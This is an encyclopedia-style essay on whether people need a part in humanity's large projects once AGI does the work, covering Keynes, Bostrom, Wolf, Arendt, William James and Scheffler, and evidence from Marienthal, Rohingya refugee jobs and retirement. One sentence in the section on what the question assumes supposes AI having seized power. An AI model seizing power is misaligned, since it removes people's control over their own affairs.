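# Meaning and purpose after AGI: do people need a part in humanity's large projects when AI does the work?

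## What is the problem of purpose after AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. With good enough robots, it would do nearly all physical work too. The problem of purpose after AGI is the question of what would be left for people to strive for, and whether a life spent enjoying what machines produce would lack something that matters.

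### Keynes and the end of the economic problem

The worry predates AI. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a world depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) looked a hundred years ahead. He expected the standard of life in the advanced countries to be four to eight times as high by then. He thought that, barring major wars and large population growth, people would have solved the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or at least have the solution in sight. He considered technological unemployment a temporary maladjustment along the way.

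Keynes dreaded what would happen once people had won the struggle to subsist. He thought they had evolved, instincts included, for that struggle, and that without it mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". He feared something like a general nervous breakdown, and thought he could already see it in people whom money had freed from necessity. The wives of the well-to-do no longer had to cook, clean and mend, and many had found nothing they liked better. He thought most of the rich had "failed disastrously" at living without duties or ties. He gave no figures for either group, so this is little more than one observer's impression of his own society.

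Keynes was hopeful all the same. He expected that three hours' work a day would satisfy most people's need to be busy, and that over time they would learn what he called the art of life. He even thought people would be better off with less "purposiveness", by which he meant caring more about the remote results of one's actions than about the actions themselves. He joked that the purposive man does not love his cat, only the cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens.

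Most of the leisure Keynes predicted has not arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), guessed that people now work perhaps a quarter less than in Keynes's day. They took most of the rest of their gains as consumption, much of it to keep up with the neighbours, and Keynes had seen that wants of that kind may have no limit. But wanting more money keeps people in work only as long as somebody will pay them, and Bostrom argues that nobody would if machines did everything better and more cheaply. People would then stop working because nobody would buy their labour, whereas Keynes pictured them being able to afford to stop.

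### From no jobs to nothing that needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) goes beyond the loss of jobs to consider what he calls the post-instrumental condition, a world in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In his review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) describes its central distinction between shallow redundancy, in which there are no jobs for people, and deep redundancy, in which almost nothing, leisure included, needs their effort.

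Under shallow redundancy, nobody hires a translator because a machine translates better for less, but she can still go for a run to get fitter. Under deep redundancy, the run is no longer useful either. Hammerton cites Bostrom's example of nanobots, microscopic machines that would condition her body while she slept. She could still run, but fitness would no longer be a reason to, since she would be just as fit without it.

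Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as easier to live with than deep redundancy. He thinks society could teach people to fill their days with art, sport, nature and conversation, and some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he gives priests and politicians as examples. Deep redundancy is also further off. To write a new language directly into someone's brain, a machine would have to read and alter millions of synapses, perhaps trillions, without damaging what is already there. Bostrom calls this a task for mature superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in almost every field. Until such AI exists, people will still have to study to learn things.

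Bostrom suggests that losing our chores could be bad for us because necessities such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth may give structure to a human life, much as a hard shell holds an insect's soft parts in shape. He does not claim to know that people would lose that structure without them. Keynes thought it would stay reasonable to work for the economic good of others after one had enough oneself. Bostrom argues that this reason to work would also disappear in the post-instrumental condition, because others would have enough too, and an AI could supply anything they lacked better than a neighbour could.

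### Meaning, purpose and happiness

Happiness, purpose and meaning are different things, though writers on this subject often use the words interchangeably. Happiness is feeling good or being satisfied. Purpose is having aims that give a person reasons to act. A life has meaning if it is worthwhile or significant.

Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), has happiness and purpose, but what he does seems to lack significance. He has rewired his own brain so that he exults in carving perfect chair legs, and the joy has not faded after hundreds of thousands of them. He has a purpose in the plain sense, because the next leg gives him a reason to pick up his tools. Calum Chace, who takes the example from Bostrom's book in his review of it, observes that Peer is never bored, yet his life is profoundly boring and without meaning.

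One can resist this verdict. If a life has meaning whenever the person living it feels that it does, Peer's has plenty, and a small adjustment to the brain would cure purposelessness after AGI. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, locates the dispute in the worry that people in such a world could feel happy and full of meaning and their feelings would be wrong. For anyone who thinks such feelings cannot be wrong, the only problem left is how to produce them, so the rest of the debate is among people who think they can be wrong.

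Bostrom himself sets a higher bar for purpose than the plain definition does. In the Clearer Thinking interview he described it as something worthwhile that a person has to work at for some time, using several of her abilities. A good deal hangs on "has to". In the plain sense purposes are cheap, and people after AGI could adopt as many as they liked. In Bostrom's sense an aim stops supplying purpose once the person could get the same result by asking a machine for it, unless doing it herself is somehow part of the aim. (His own proposals for a good life in such a world, games and traditions among them, mostly exploit that exception.)

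### Authors or audience

In a large common project, many people work for years toward a result they value beyond their private lives, such as a cathedral, a Moon landing or the cure for a disease. People have had to carry out such projects themselves because there was nobody else to do it. AGI could do the work instead. People would then receive the cure for a disease, and be grateful for it, without having had to find it themselves.

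Alexander writes that in Bostrom's utopia, whatever science has yet to discover is beyond human reach: "You will not be asked to help". People could still study and admire the finished discoveries. They would watch humanity's achievements and benefit from them without bringing them about. This is the simplest form of the spectator problem, which is a convenient label rather than an established term.

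Gervet's short essay *Does meaning require authorship?* (2026) responds to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Gervet praises Amodei for accepting that an AI more capable than people in most fields that matter would drive most of the progress in them, and that talk of humans staying in the driver's seat is probably wishful. He then frames the problem as whether humans can still be "authors of history, or only its audience". For many people, he writes, meaning comes from being a cause. They worry less about running out of things to do than about the future no longer depending on what they do. He leaves open whether meaning requires authorship and whether being the audience would be enough.

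Keynes had used a joke to make nearly the same point. He quotes the epitaph an old charwoman supposedly wrote for herself, in which she looks forward to a heaven full of music where she will "have nothing to do with the singing". He answers that life in the age of leisure will be tolerable only for those who take part in the singing, and that few of us can sing.

That last remark is awkward for anyone who takes the spectator problem seriously, because if few can sing, most people are already spectators. Alexander argues that most people today are getting by, not transforming society or pursuing a social mission, and that they could go on getting by in utopia in much more comfort. On this view, AGI would take authorship away from a small number of scientists, founders and statesmen, but not from the majority, who never had it.

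The objection is strong against the claim that everyone now makes history. It is weaker against a more modest claim, since many people who will never appear in a history book have knowingly contributed to something large. Gervet's "humans" is also ambiguous. He may mean that each person needs a part in the story, or that it matters to people generally that some humans are writing it. A bus driver might care a lot that humans build rockets and hardly at all about helping to build them.

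AGI could create the spectator problem without nanobots or brain editing, because research, medicine and engineering are work, and AGI by definition does such work at least as well as people do. A scientist could lose her part in curing a disease while still benefiting from her morning run. The problem would therefore arise with shallow redundancy, which Bostrom regards as the milder kind, and people might face it well before the stranger questions that take up most of his book.

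### Income, useful work and a part in what humanity does

When people say that AI will take away their purpose, they may have any of three losses in mind.

The loss of income is the most familiar loss and, in principle, the easiest to repair, because money can come from sources other than wages. A pensioner, for example, may live comfortably without earning a wage.

Useful work is work that somebody would miss if it weren't done. A parent cooking supper is doing useful work, even though it is unpaid. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom mentions the pride people take in being a breadwinner, contributing to society, or at least helping their families. A monthly cheque from the government would cover the breadwinner's bills but would not provide that pride.

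Having a part in humanity's large projects is different from being paid or being needed by the people around you. A hairdresser is useful to her customers every week, but her work may not belong to any large common project. An amateur astronomer who reports a new comet has a small part in one, though he earns nothing from it and his neighbors might not miss him.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one loss can leave the others untouched. Suppose governments share out the wealth that AI creates and customers still prefer human hairdressers, but AI does all the science and builds everything new. People would have incomes and some useful work, but no part in humanity's large projects. Gervet's examples don't separate being useful to particular people from having a place in something larger. The doctor who wants to save lives and the teacher who wants to shape the next generation are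 useful to particular people, while the scientist who wants to make the discovery seeks a place in something larger. Evidence about unemployment also makes the losses hard to separate, since a steelworker whose mill closes may lose his wage, his usefulness and his share in a common enterprise at once.

### What the question takes for granted

The inquiry starts from the optimistic assumption that AI is safe, people share its benefits widely, and it outperforms them at practically everything. Bostrom similarly assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and put it to good use. He told Clearer Thinking that his book deliberately sets aside how to get AI to do what people want, how to govern its use, and how to treat digital minds, so that it can reach the question "What then?" He added that most effort should still go into getting there. The assumption is useful because it removes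 more obvious complaints. If AI had seized power, or a few owners had kept the proceeds, a lack of purpose would be a minor concern. If something is still wrong when people are safe and well provided for, the likely cause is that they are no longer needed.

Chace finds Bostrom's version implausible because every problem people have solved so far has uncovered several new ones. He may well be right about that, but the spectator problem would remain however many new problems appeared, because AI, not people, would solve them.

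In autumn 2026 AI was still some way from being able to do the work of humanity's large projects. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed on 2 November that AI was now generally smarter than the best scientists (JawaPos, *Sam Altman Sebut AI Kini Lampaui Ilmuwan Terbaik*, 2026). But when Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading models the regular work of their own research institute in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the two best met 65% of the standards for a human employee, and the institute would have rejected or revised the work on every task. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, up from 23% in March. OpenAI also acknowledges that it must still solve new technical and governance problems for people to keep oversight of such systems.

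Some informed people doubt that AI will take over human work in the way the thought experiment suggests. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) accepts that AI could speed up its own development, but he denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects radically different jobs and a lot of adaptation. If he is right, the problem of purpose would reach people one occupation at a time, and people in some occupations might never face it.

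## Do people need a part in large common projects?

Gervet left open whether a meaningful life requires authorship. Someone who thinks it does, at least where humanity's large projects are concerned, needs an argument along these lines:

1. A meaningful life requires contributing to something whose value lies beyond oneself.
2. Private life does not supply enough of this.
3. Large common projects do supply it.
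4. So a world that closes those projects to people takes away something they need.

The premises come from different writers, none of whom was discussing AGI, and some are much better supported than others.

### Something beyond oneself

The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that a meaningful life has to involve something outside itself. On her view, meaning arises when a person loves something worthy of love and engages with it in a positive way. Her account combines two pieces of popular advice, each of which she considers half right. She takes from "find your passion" the idea that a person has to care about what she does, and from the advice to get involved in something "larger than oneself" the idea that the thing has to be worth caring about.

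To show that caring is not enough, Wolf borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Taylor. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a rock up a hill forever. Taylor imagines that they take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that makes him love pushing the rock more than anything else. Taylor thinks Sisyphus now has a good life. Wolf suspects that he is either deluded about what he is doing or too dull to notice that it is futile. She thinks he may even be worse off than before. Peer, with his hundreds of thousands of chair legs, is in much the same position.

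Wolf also requires activity. Recognising and approving of something valuable does not make a life meaningful. A person has to "create it, protect it, promote it, honor it", or affirm it in some other way. A lecture handout on her account from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) lists three lives that fall short. "Blob" does nothing much, "Useless" is busy with something worthless, and "Bankrupt" pursues something valuable and fails. Someone who only watches while AI cures diseases might seem to be a Blob, but a woman who reads up on a new vaccine and talks her neighbours into having it is promoting something valuable, even though she did not help invent it.

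Wolf concludes that the phrase "larger than oneself" had better mean "other than oneself", which doesn't require a large common project. She argues that "larger" can't refer to size, because Sisyphus's rock may be very large and pushing it doesn't make his life meaningful. Nor can it mean "more valuable". A disabled partner or a frail parent is worth exactly as much as the person caring for them, so a life spent on that care would not count. On her reading, the value must have its source outside the person, and that source can be one needy individual as well as a crowd, or an activity such as philosophy or basketball.

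Read this way, the first premise is plausible, but it gives the argument very little support. Wolf's examples of acting out of love include visiting a brother in hospital, helping a friend move a sofa, and staying up all night to sew a daughter's butterfly costume. A person could fill a life with such acts without taking part in a large project, such as building a cathedral or a rocket.

Wolf does not claim that everybody needs even this much. She traces the need to two wishes, which she calls "pervasive, even if not universal": to see one's life as worthwhile from some point of view besides one's own, and to belong to a community, if only an imagined one, that shares one's values. Some people want more, and are upset that they are tiny in a vast universe and will never have a lasting effect on it. Wolf replies that they will have to get over this desire because nothing can satisfy it.

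Wolf's account is most open to challenge on what makes an activity worthy, since she offers no theory of worth. She considers usefulness as one mark of a worthy activity. That would be bad news after AGI, though it is hard to see how basketball would count as useful. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt also ties meaning to love, but he rejects her conditions on what is worth loving. Anyone who agrees with him will find the first premise too strong, even in its modest form.

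### Is private life enough?

If caring for one person can make a life meaningful, the argument needs another reason to think private life falls short. The political theorist Hannah Arendt offers one in *The Human Condition* (1958). She divides active life into labour, work and action. Labour keeps bodies alive, and its products disappear as people use them. After a family eats supper, for example, someone has to cook again the next day. Work makes durable things, such as tables and cathedrals, that can outlast their makers. Action happens directly between people, rather than through things. It depends on no two people being alike, so that each can begin something new. Founding a republic and keeping one going are both examples of action.

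Arendt expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades. She foresaw "a society of laborers without labor" and thought nothing could be worse. She saw freedom from labour as a privilege that only a few had ever had, but she feared that modern people, even presidents and prime ministers, had come to regard everything they did as a job and had forgotten the higher activities that made this freedom worth having.

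Arendt thinks private life lacks a place to excel. A citizen of a Greek city had one life that was his own and another that he shared with his fellow citizens. Excellence belongs to the shared life, she says, because by definition it requires the presence of others, particularly one's peers. Being an admirable father is not excellence in this sense, because a man's children are not his peers.

Private life does limit people's chances to distinguish themselves, but it isn't clear why meaning should require distinction. Wolf's carer, for example, is not trying to stand out. The Greek arrangement also excluded most of the people who lived under it, since women and slaves stayed in the household so that citizens could leave it. Arendt cites, as a plain statement of fact, Homer's line that slavery takes away half of a man's excellence. If a life had little meaning without a place in public life,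 then most Greeks lived lives with little meaning.

Arendt's categories also make it harder to use her to defend a human part in science and engineering. Rockets and vaccines are things, so making them belongs to what she calls work. An AI that was better than people at making everything would relieve them of labour and work, but they would still have action unless they handed that over as well. Strictly speaking, Arendt gives people a reason to want a town meeting rather than a space programme. Thinking, which she calls the highest and perhaps purest human activity but leaves out of the book, doesn't require a space programme either.

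History seems to count heavily against the second premise, because most people never had a part in any grand project. Arendt writes that in feudal society the household absorbed all secular activities and no public realm remained. But she adds that after the fall of Rome the Catholic Church gave people a substitute for citizenship, and its splendour contrasted with "the darkness of everyday life". A peasant who hadn't helped build the cathedral could still pray in it. Worship lets people take part in something very large, and an AI could hardly worship for them.

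Nearly all of those peasants had someone who depended on them, in the fields or at home. Their lives are good evidence that people can find meaning without a part in a large project like the Moon landing, but much weaker evidence about whether people can find it when nobody needs them for anything.

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks that meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, and that private life supplies most of what people need. He discusses work and meaning only briefly, which he attributes to a lack of clear answers, and he finds the question of how people would support themselves harder than that of meaning. He thinks it is probably a mistake to call a task meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. Those who want a sense of accomplishment could still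 spend years on something very difficult, as people now do when they start research projects or found companies. He also says that hunter-gatherers might have thought our society had no purpose because it lacks the hunt and its rituals.

The comparison with people who are not the best is weaker than it looks, and Amodei partly concedes the reason. A mediocre nurse is still needed because the best nurse in the world cannot be on every ward. Economists call this comparative advantage: people can contribute by doing work that others would do better but have no time for. Amodei expects comparative advantage to stop protecting human work in the long run, once AI is cheap and effective enough. His examples of difficult tasks have a similar weakness. Someone who spends years on research today usually hopes to find out something that people would otherwise not have known. Amodei says it wouldn't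 matter very much to him if an AI could do the task better, but other people may not feel the same way.

He does not seem entirely content with private life himself. Near the end of the essay he predicts that watching long-held ideals come true will move many people to tears. In the last line he tells readers they have the opportunity to play a small role in making it happen. Apparently he thinks people would want both to watch and to take part.

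David Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, is more at ease with the loss of work. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn that averts disaster.) He argues that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many other people enjoy the company at work but not the tasks. After AGI they could keep the company and drop the tedium, in what he calls a greatly improved version of village life. Some old meanings would fade and new ones would replace them, as has always happened. He anticipates the complaint that village life seems constricted and repetitive.

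Chapman bases this on a more radical claim, that "Meaning is only ever right here and right now". He thinks hope devalues the actual world, much as Keynes thought that purposive people neglect the present for the future. His objection clearly applies to large common projects, since the people who dig the foundations of a cathedral may never see it finished. But meaning in the present is hard to separate from the future. A mason who enjoys cutting a stone may be enjoying it as part of a cathedral, and he might enjoy it less if he learned that the cathedral would not be built. Chapman also gives no figures for how many people find their work meaningful, and even a minority of workers could be a great many people.

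*Work Will Always Matter*, an essay in the magazine Commonplace, takes the opposite view, that work is good in itself and part of being fully human. It quotes the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, who says that people who cannot work are often miserable even when they have what they need, because the desire to be useful is a fundamental drive. But its example of good work, taken from the philosopher Jeffrey Hanson, is a carpenter who knows his wood and makes something that meets a genuine need. The carpenter belongs to no large common project. If the essay is right, people need useful work, but they could have it without a part in humanity's large projects.

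Even if private life is too small, people may not need anything as large as a Moon landing. Choirs, congregations, parish councils and volunteer fire brigades fall between the two. In her introduction to Arendt, Margaret Canovan recalls Arendt's enthusiasm for the grassroots citizens' councils of the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. The argument's worst gap is probably that it leaves out everything between the family and humanity's great undertakings.

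### What large projects give people

The best argument that people need a part in large common projects comes from *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910), by the American philosopher William James. James was a pacifist who wanted war outlawed, but he thought his fellow pacifists did not understand why people were attached to it. They offered utopias with high wages and short hours, which he said tasted "mawkish and dishwatery" to anyone with a sense of life's harsher side. He wrote that a lasting peace economy could not be a simple pleasure economy.

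According to James, an army gives a man the knowledge that "the service of the collectivity that owns him needs him". This gives dignity to all his qualities, and if he is proud of the collectivity, his pride in himself rises too. To achieve the same effect peacefully, James proposed conscripting the young for some years into an "army enlisted against Nature", which would send them to work in coal mines, on freight trains, in fishing fleets in December, and at dishwashing, road-building and constructing the frames of skyscrapers. He also thought it unfair that some people had nothing but toil while others, no more deserving, had none.

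James's scheme offers young people hardship and the knowledge that others need their work. After AGI, it could still offer the hardship but not that knowledge. In 1910, people had to dig the coal. Once machines caught all the fish, a government could still send its young people out with the fishing fleet, and they might well come back tougher. James would have seen some value in that, since he thought mankind had a duty to preserve the military character, as an end in itself if not for use. But the dignity he describes depends on knowing that the community needs you, and these recruits would know that it did not.

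Another of his observations makes the difficulty worse. He says that hardly any Americans would agree to erase the Civil War from history and put a peaceful transition in its place, but that none would start another in cold blood to gain a similar legacy. People treasure the memory of what they had to do, but they would be ashamed to create the need for the sake of the memory. A project that a government invented after AGI to give its citizens a purpose would face a milder version of the same problem.

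James had little evidence for any of this beyond the writings of militarists and his own sense of what moves people. He admitted that both sides were on "imaginative and sentimental ground". He also wrote as if all his conscripts would be men, whom women would value more highly on their return. Women would presumably have to find dignity in some other way.

Large projects have also often used people up. James acknowledged that a community that needs a man may also own him. He listed obedience to command among the virtues that states would still require, and he wrote that what a whole community comes to believe in "grasps the individual as in a vise". His survey of ancient war includes soldiers whose part in a large project was to plunder and enslave. After they conquered Greece, the Roman Senate rewarded them with the old kingdom of Epirus, where they sacked seventy cities and carried off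 150,000 people as slaves.

Canovan describes a related danger that Arendt saw in politics. A craftsman forces raw material to fit his model. When leaders try to make a new society the same way, they treat its people as material and give them no say. Canovan cites Mussolini, who admired Lenin as an artist whose medium was men. Even in less extreme cases, taking part does not guarantee meaning. Wolf mentions conscripted soldiers and assembly-line workers who know their work is valuable but cannot take pride in it, and who reasonably feel that their lives lack something.

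Large projects may still give people something valuable, but only if the members care about the goal, and probably only if they were free to refuse. AGI would make forced participation less likely, because a state that no longer needs people to dig its canals has less reason to conscript them. People would also no longer have to die doing this work.

### If humanity had no future

In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses a thought experiment to ask how far people's lives depend on the life of humanity. By "afterlife" he means other people going on living after one has died. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* describes his two scenarios. In one, you learn that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. In the other, humanity faces extinction because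 nobody can have children any more. As the philosopher Travis Timmerman notes, you live out your natural life in either case, so any dismay you feel is not about dying early.

Scheffler conjectures that people would lose confidence in much of what they do. The summary in Bioethics Today starts with the activities that most obviously need a future, including medical research, political activism, institutional reform and having children. It then covers art, music, literature and philosophy, and finally the pleasures of food, drink and sex, where the claim is most provocative. According to another handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), the dismay comes before any calculation of consequences. Scheffler explains it by saying that valuing something partly means wanting it to last.

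If Scheffler is right, Chapman is wrong to think that meaning is only ever here and now. But Scheffler's doomsday thought experiment shows at most that people need humanity to have a future, not that they need to contribute to its large projects. Under doomsday, a cancer researcher's project loses its point because no one will be left to benefit. After AGI, it would lose its point because cancer had been cured, and humanity would carry on. His more provocative examples are even evidence against a need to contribute. If the pleasure of a good dinner depends on humanity's survival, then everyone who enjoys a dinner already relies on something very large without doing anything for it.

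The spectator problem needs a different thought experiment. Suppose a physicist learns that humanity will flourish for a million years, but that no human will ever again add to what is known. She might well lose heart, while a gardener who heard the same news might carry on gardening. Whether people need a part in humanity's large projects seems to depend on what they love, as we would expect from Wolf's account.

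Some critics also doubt the original conjecture. In a published comment on the lectures, Frankfurt suggested that many things people value for their own sake would keep their value in the doomsday scenario. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects to Scheffler's use of the novel *The Children of Men*. In the story, the present generation will die and no other will follow it, so a reader's horror doesn't show which of these two catastrophes is worse. Hiller adds that how people value future generations is an empirical question that philosophers should take to social scientists.

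### Would the projects really close?

The argument's conclusion applies to a world that closes large projects to people. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, expects nearly the opposite for a long time. In a talk at Google DeepMind in July, he predicted that people would be "drenched in meaning" to the point of exhaustion, because AI would oblige them to rebuild all human institutions. He called this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. The United States took forty years to distribute electricity well. He doesn't think AI will take that long, but he is sure it will take more than a year or two, because it involves people, who are slow.

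Cowen does not expect mass unemployment. He expects many people to gather data for AI systems, and others to run experiments or serve as subjects in them. Americans and Britons would go abroad to help other countries adopt AI on terms those countries could accept. People would also argue about where legitimate authority lies, and insist on doing so themselves even though the AIs could argue better. He does not promise that the rebuilding will go well, and cites Buffalo, New York, as a warning, because he finds its pre-1940 buildings gorgeous and those built after the Second World War horrible.

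This is a serious reply for anyone alive now. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* likewise describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that will test the whole species, and getting through it safely would be as large a common project as any before it. But Cowen limits his claim to the transition. He allows that people may end up playing the flute and petting sheep in some very distant future, and the argument is about that future.

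Cowen also uses "meaning" loosely. Much of what he describes is high stakes and hard work, as when an eighteen-year-old has to master each new model for fear of falling behind. Wolf would ask whether the eighteen-year-old cares about what he is doing and whether it is worth caring about. The rebuilding also may not need many people. One of Cowen's examples is an institute that advertised for one person who, with AI agents, would do the work of a whole think tank. If every think tank in Washington were rebuilt like that, most of the people who now work in them would have no part in the great task.

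### Everyone, some people, or a civilisation

The claim that people need a part in large common projects could mean that every person needs one, that some people do, or that a civilisation does even if most of its members don't.

Not every person needs a part in a large common project. Wolf's carer, who spends her life looking after a frail parent, can have a meaningful life without one, and so could most of the people who have ever lived. Her life would perhaps be better still if she also had a share in curing her parent's disease, but that would only show that the share is a benefit, when the argument was supposed to show that she needs it.

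The claim that some people need such a part still holds, and Wolf's account explains why. People find meaning in what they love, and some of them love things that exist only on a large scale. A woman who has spent thirty years on particle physics can't replace it with gardening merely because gardening is also worthwhile. Wolf tells people who want to leave a mark on the universe to get over it, but that response doesn't apply to the physicist, because wanting to help find something out is a modest ambition. Thousands of researchers now satisfy it, but AGI might make that impossible.

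We don't know how many people are like this, or whether there would always be such people. The physicist formed her attachment while physics was open to her. Amodei's hunter-gatherers would have grieved for the hunt, but their descendants mostly do not miss it, and children born after AGI might not miss research either. James wrote that our ancestors had bred pugnacity into "our bone and marrow", and that thousands of years of peace would not breed it out. If the wish for a part in large projects is bred into us in the same way, it would outlast the physicist's generation, but James made the claim only about pugnacity. Neither he nor Amodei offers evidence that would settle the question.

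One version of the claim about civilisations comes from James, who thought that states need shared discipline to hold them together and would be in danger without it. He gave little support for this empirical claim, but *A Call to Arms?*, a recent article on his essay, still treats how to maintain unity and civic virtue without a threat as a pressing question. Another version starts from Scheffler. A commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies takes him to show that what we value depends on "the continued existence of beings like us, living lives like ours". Humanity would go on existing after AGI, but people's lives might not be much like ours. That may be a reason to want some people to go on doing science, but it is a weak one, because lives have changed enormously before and people still found things to value.

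The version that draws on Arendt is stronger. If nobody begins anything new or argues about common affairs, there is no public life for anyone to join, and machines cannot create one by arguing on people's behalf. So a civilisation plausibly needs some of its members, and preferably many, to take part in deciding what it does. But that does not mean it needs human physicists. A society whose citizens governed themselves and left all of science to machines would have what Arendt cared about most, but the woman with thirty years in particle physics would still have lost her life's work.

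## What happens to people who lose work or a common cause?

Nobody has yet lost a large common project to AGI, so we have no direct evidence of how someone like the particle physicist would react. The nearest evidence comes from people who lost their jobs, people who retired, and people who found a common cause in a war or disaster.

### A village without its mill

Marienthal was an Austrian village that depended on one textile mill, which closed in the slump that began in 1929. The social researchers Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described what followed in *Marienthal* (1933). By the time their team arrived, most families had nobody in work. The team recorded meals and household budgets, collected diaries of how people spent the day, counted library loans and timed people walking down the main street.

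Library loans fell by about half in two years, even though people had whole days free and the library had stopped charging. Men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often, and many could hardly say what they had done since morning. The women had lost their wages too, but they still had households to run, which gave their days some structure. People also took less part in clubs and politics, although they had far more time for both. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman from the village who longed to go back to the factory, not only for the money but because, stuck at home between four walls, "one isn't really alive".

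The study covered one village, with no similar village for comparison. The families lived on relief payments worth a fraction of their old wages, and some went hungry. Hunger also makes people walk slowly, so poverty could explain much of what the team saw.

Jahoda later tried to work out what the villagers had lost besides money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) gives her list of five unintended benefits of employment: a structure for the day, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and collective purpose, meaning shared goals that go beyond a person's own. The psychologist David Fryer disagreed with her. He thought the harm came mainly from the loss of income, because people without money can't plan or act on their plans.

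Collective purpose is the item on Jahoda's list closest to a part in a common project. Chan and colleagues report a study by Creed and Macintyre that tested her list against Fryer's view among unemployed Australians. Financial strain predicted wellbeing best. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. This somewhat supports the idea that shared goals matter, but the study measured people only once, and someone who is already depressed may see little purpose in anything. The shared goals also did not have to be large, since a choir or a football club has them too.

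Another difficulty is that people who lose their jobs may have been unwell beforehand. Studies of plant closures deal with this because when a whole plant shuts, the healthy and the unwell lose their jobs together. In a Danish study that Chan and colleagues cite, mortality among workers who lost their jobs this way was 79% higher in the year of the closure and still 11% higher twenty years later. Denmark has a generous welfare system, so poverty is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

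Some research finds, however, that unemployed people's mood during the day is on average about as good as that of people with jobs, because they replace tasks they dislike with leisure. They are still much less satisfied with their lives. A spectator after AGI might be in the same position, enjoying each day but judging that her life was not going well. But people who want a job and can't find one have a reason to be dissatisfied that the spectator would lack. Being satisfied with one's life is also different from finding it meaningful.

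### The same money, with and without work

The best evidence that work does people good apart from the pay comes from an experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. The refugees had fled massacres in Myanmar, and Bangladesh does not allow them formal employment. Hussam and colleagues recruited 745 adults who had not worked in the previous two weeks and, for eight weeks, assigned the blocks where they lived at random to one of three conditions:

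- In 83 blocks, participants worked about three days a week for 150 taka (about $1.77) a day.
- In 33 blocks, participants received the same weekly total, 450 taka, for answering a five-minute survey.
- In the other 33 blocks, participants answered the survey for 50 taka a week.

The researchers estimated that 450 taka at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week. The job was to walk around the block four times a day and mark on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. It took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers told the workers that accurate records would help aid organisations provide services.

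Work raised an index of mental and social wellbeing by 0.21 compared with the group that received 50 taka. Cash raised it by 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. The workers' depression scores improved by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores typically spread). For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence began the study 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where good scores are hard to fake to please an interviewer.

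After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work, and about 70% were willing to do it for no pay. The researchers offered those willing 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, to answer a short survey instead. Most still preferred to work unpaid. In the abstract of the published article, Hussam and colleagues report that 66% of workers would give up cash to work for free, but the detailed figures in their earlier working paper come to about 55%.

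The results are less clear about why the work helped, which is the question that matters most for common projects. Hussam and colleagues asked participants to rate themselves on a scale where ten was the person who brought most value to their family, and then to do the same for their community. Work raised participants' view of their standing in the family by 0.17 standard deviations more than cash did. It raised their view of their standing in the community by less, and most of that gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the change within the family. The pattern was strongest among men. Cash without work lowered men's view of their standing in the family, while women's rose with either work or cash.

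So the refugees seem to have gained the breadwinner's pride that Bostrom mentions, more than any pride in helping aid organisations understand the camp. That would make the experiment good evidence that useful work is valuable, but poor evidence that having a part in something large is. But rank in the community is a crude measure of purpose, because someone can believe that his work serves the camp without thinking that anyone admires him for it. Hussam and colleagues also point out that they did not vary the purpose of the work, so they cannot rule out that it mattered. They could have tested this by having another group of workers make the same rounds knowing that nobody would use the sheets.

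The setting also limits how widely the result applies. The participants had very little to do, and only 11% had worked in the previous month. Part-time jobs with considerate employers were rare in the camp, and the researchers warn against assuming that other jobs would help other people as much.

### Leaving work by choice

Retirement is the obvious counterexample to the idea that people need work. Chan and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, compared retirees with the unemployed, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. They found that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, wellbeing changed little for about 70% of people, dipped and recovered for 25%, and improved for 5%. It found no group that suffered lasting harm, but it included only people who lived for about eight years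 after retiring, so it may have missed some of those who did worst.

After people retire, their memory and other mental abilities decline faster, and they report slightly less purpose on average. But people who leave physically hard jobs in which they had little say often report more purpose afterwards. Older adults seem to benefit from as little as an hour or two of volunteering a week, although people who volunteer may be healthier and more sociable to begin with.

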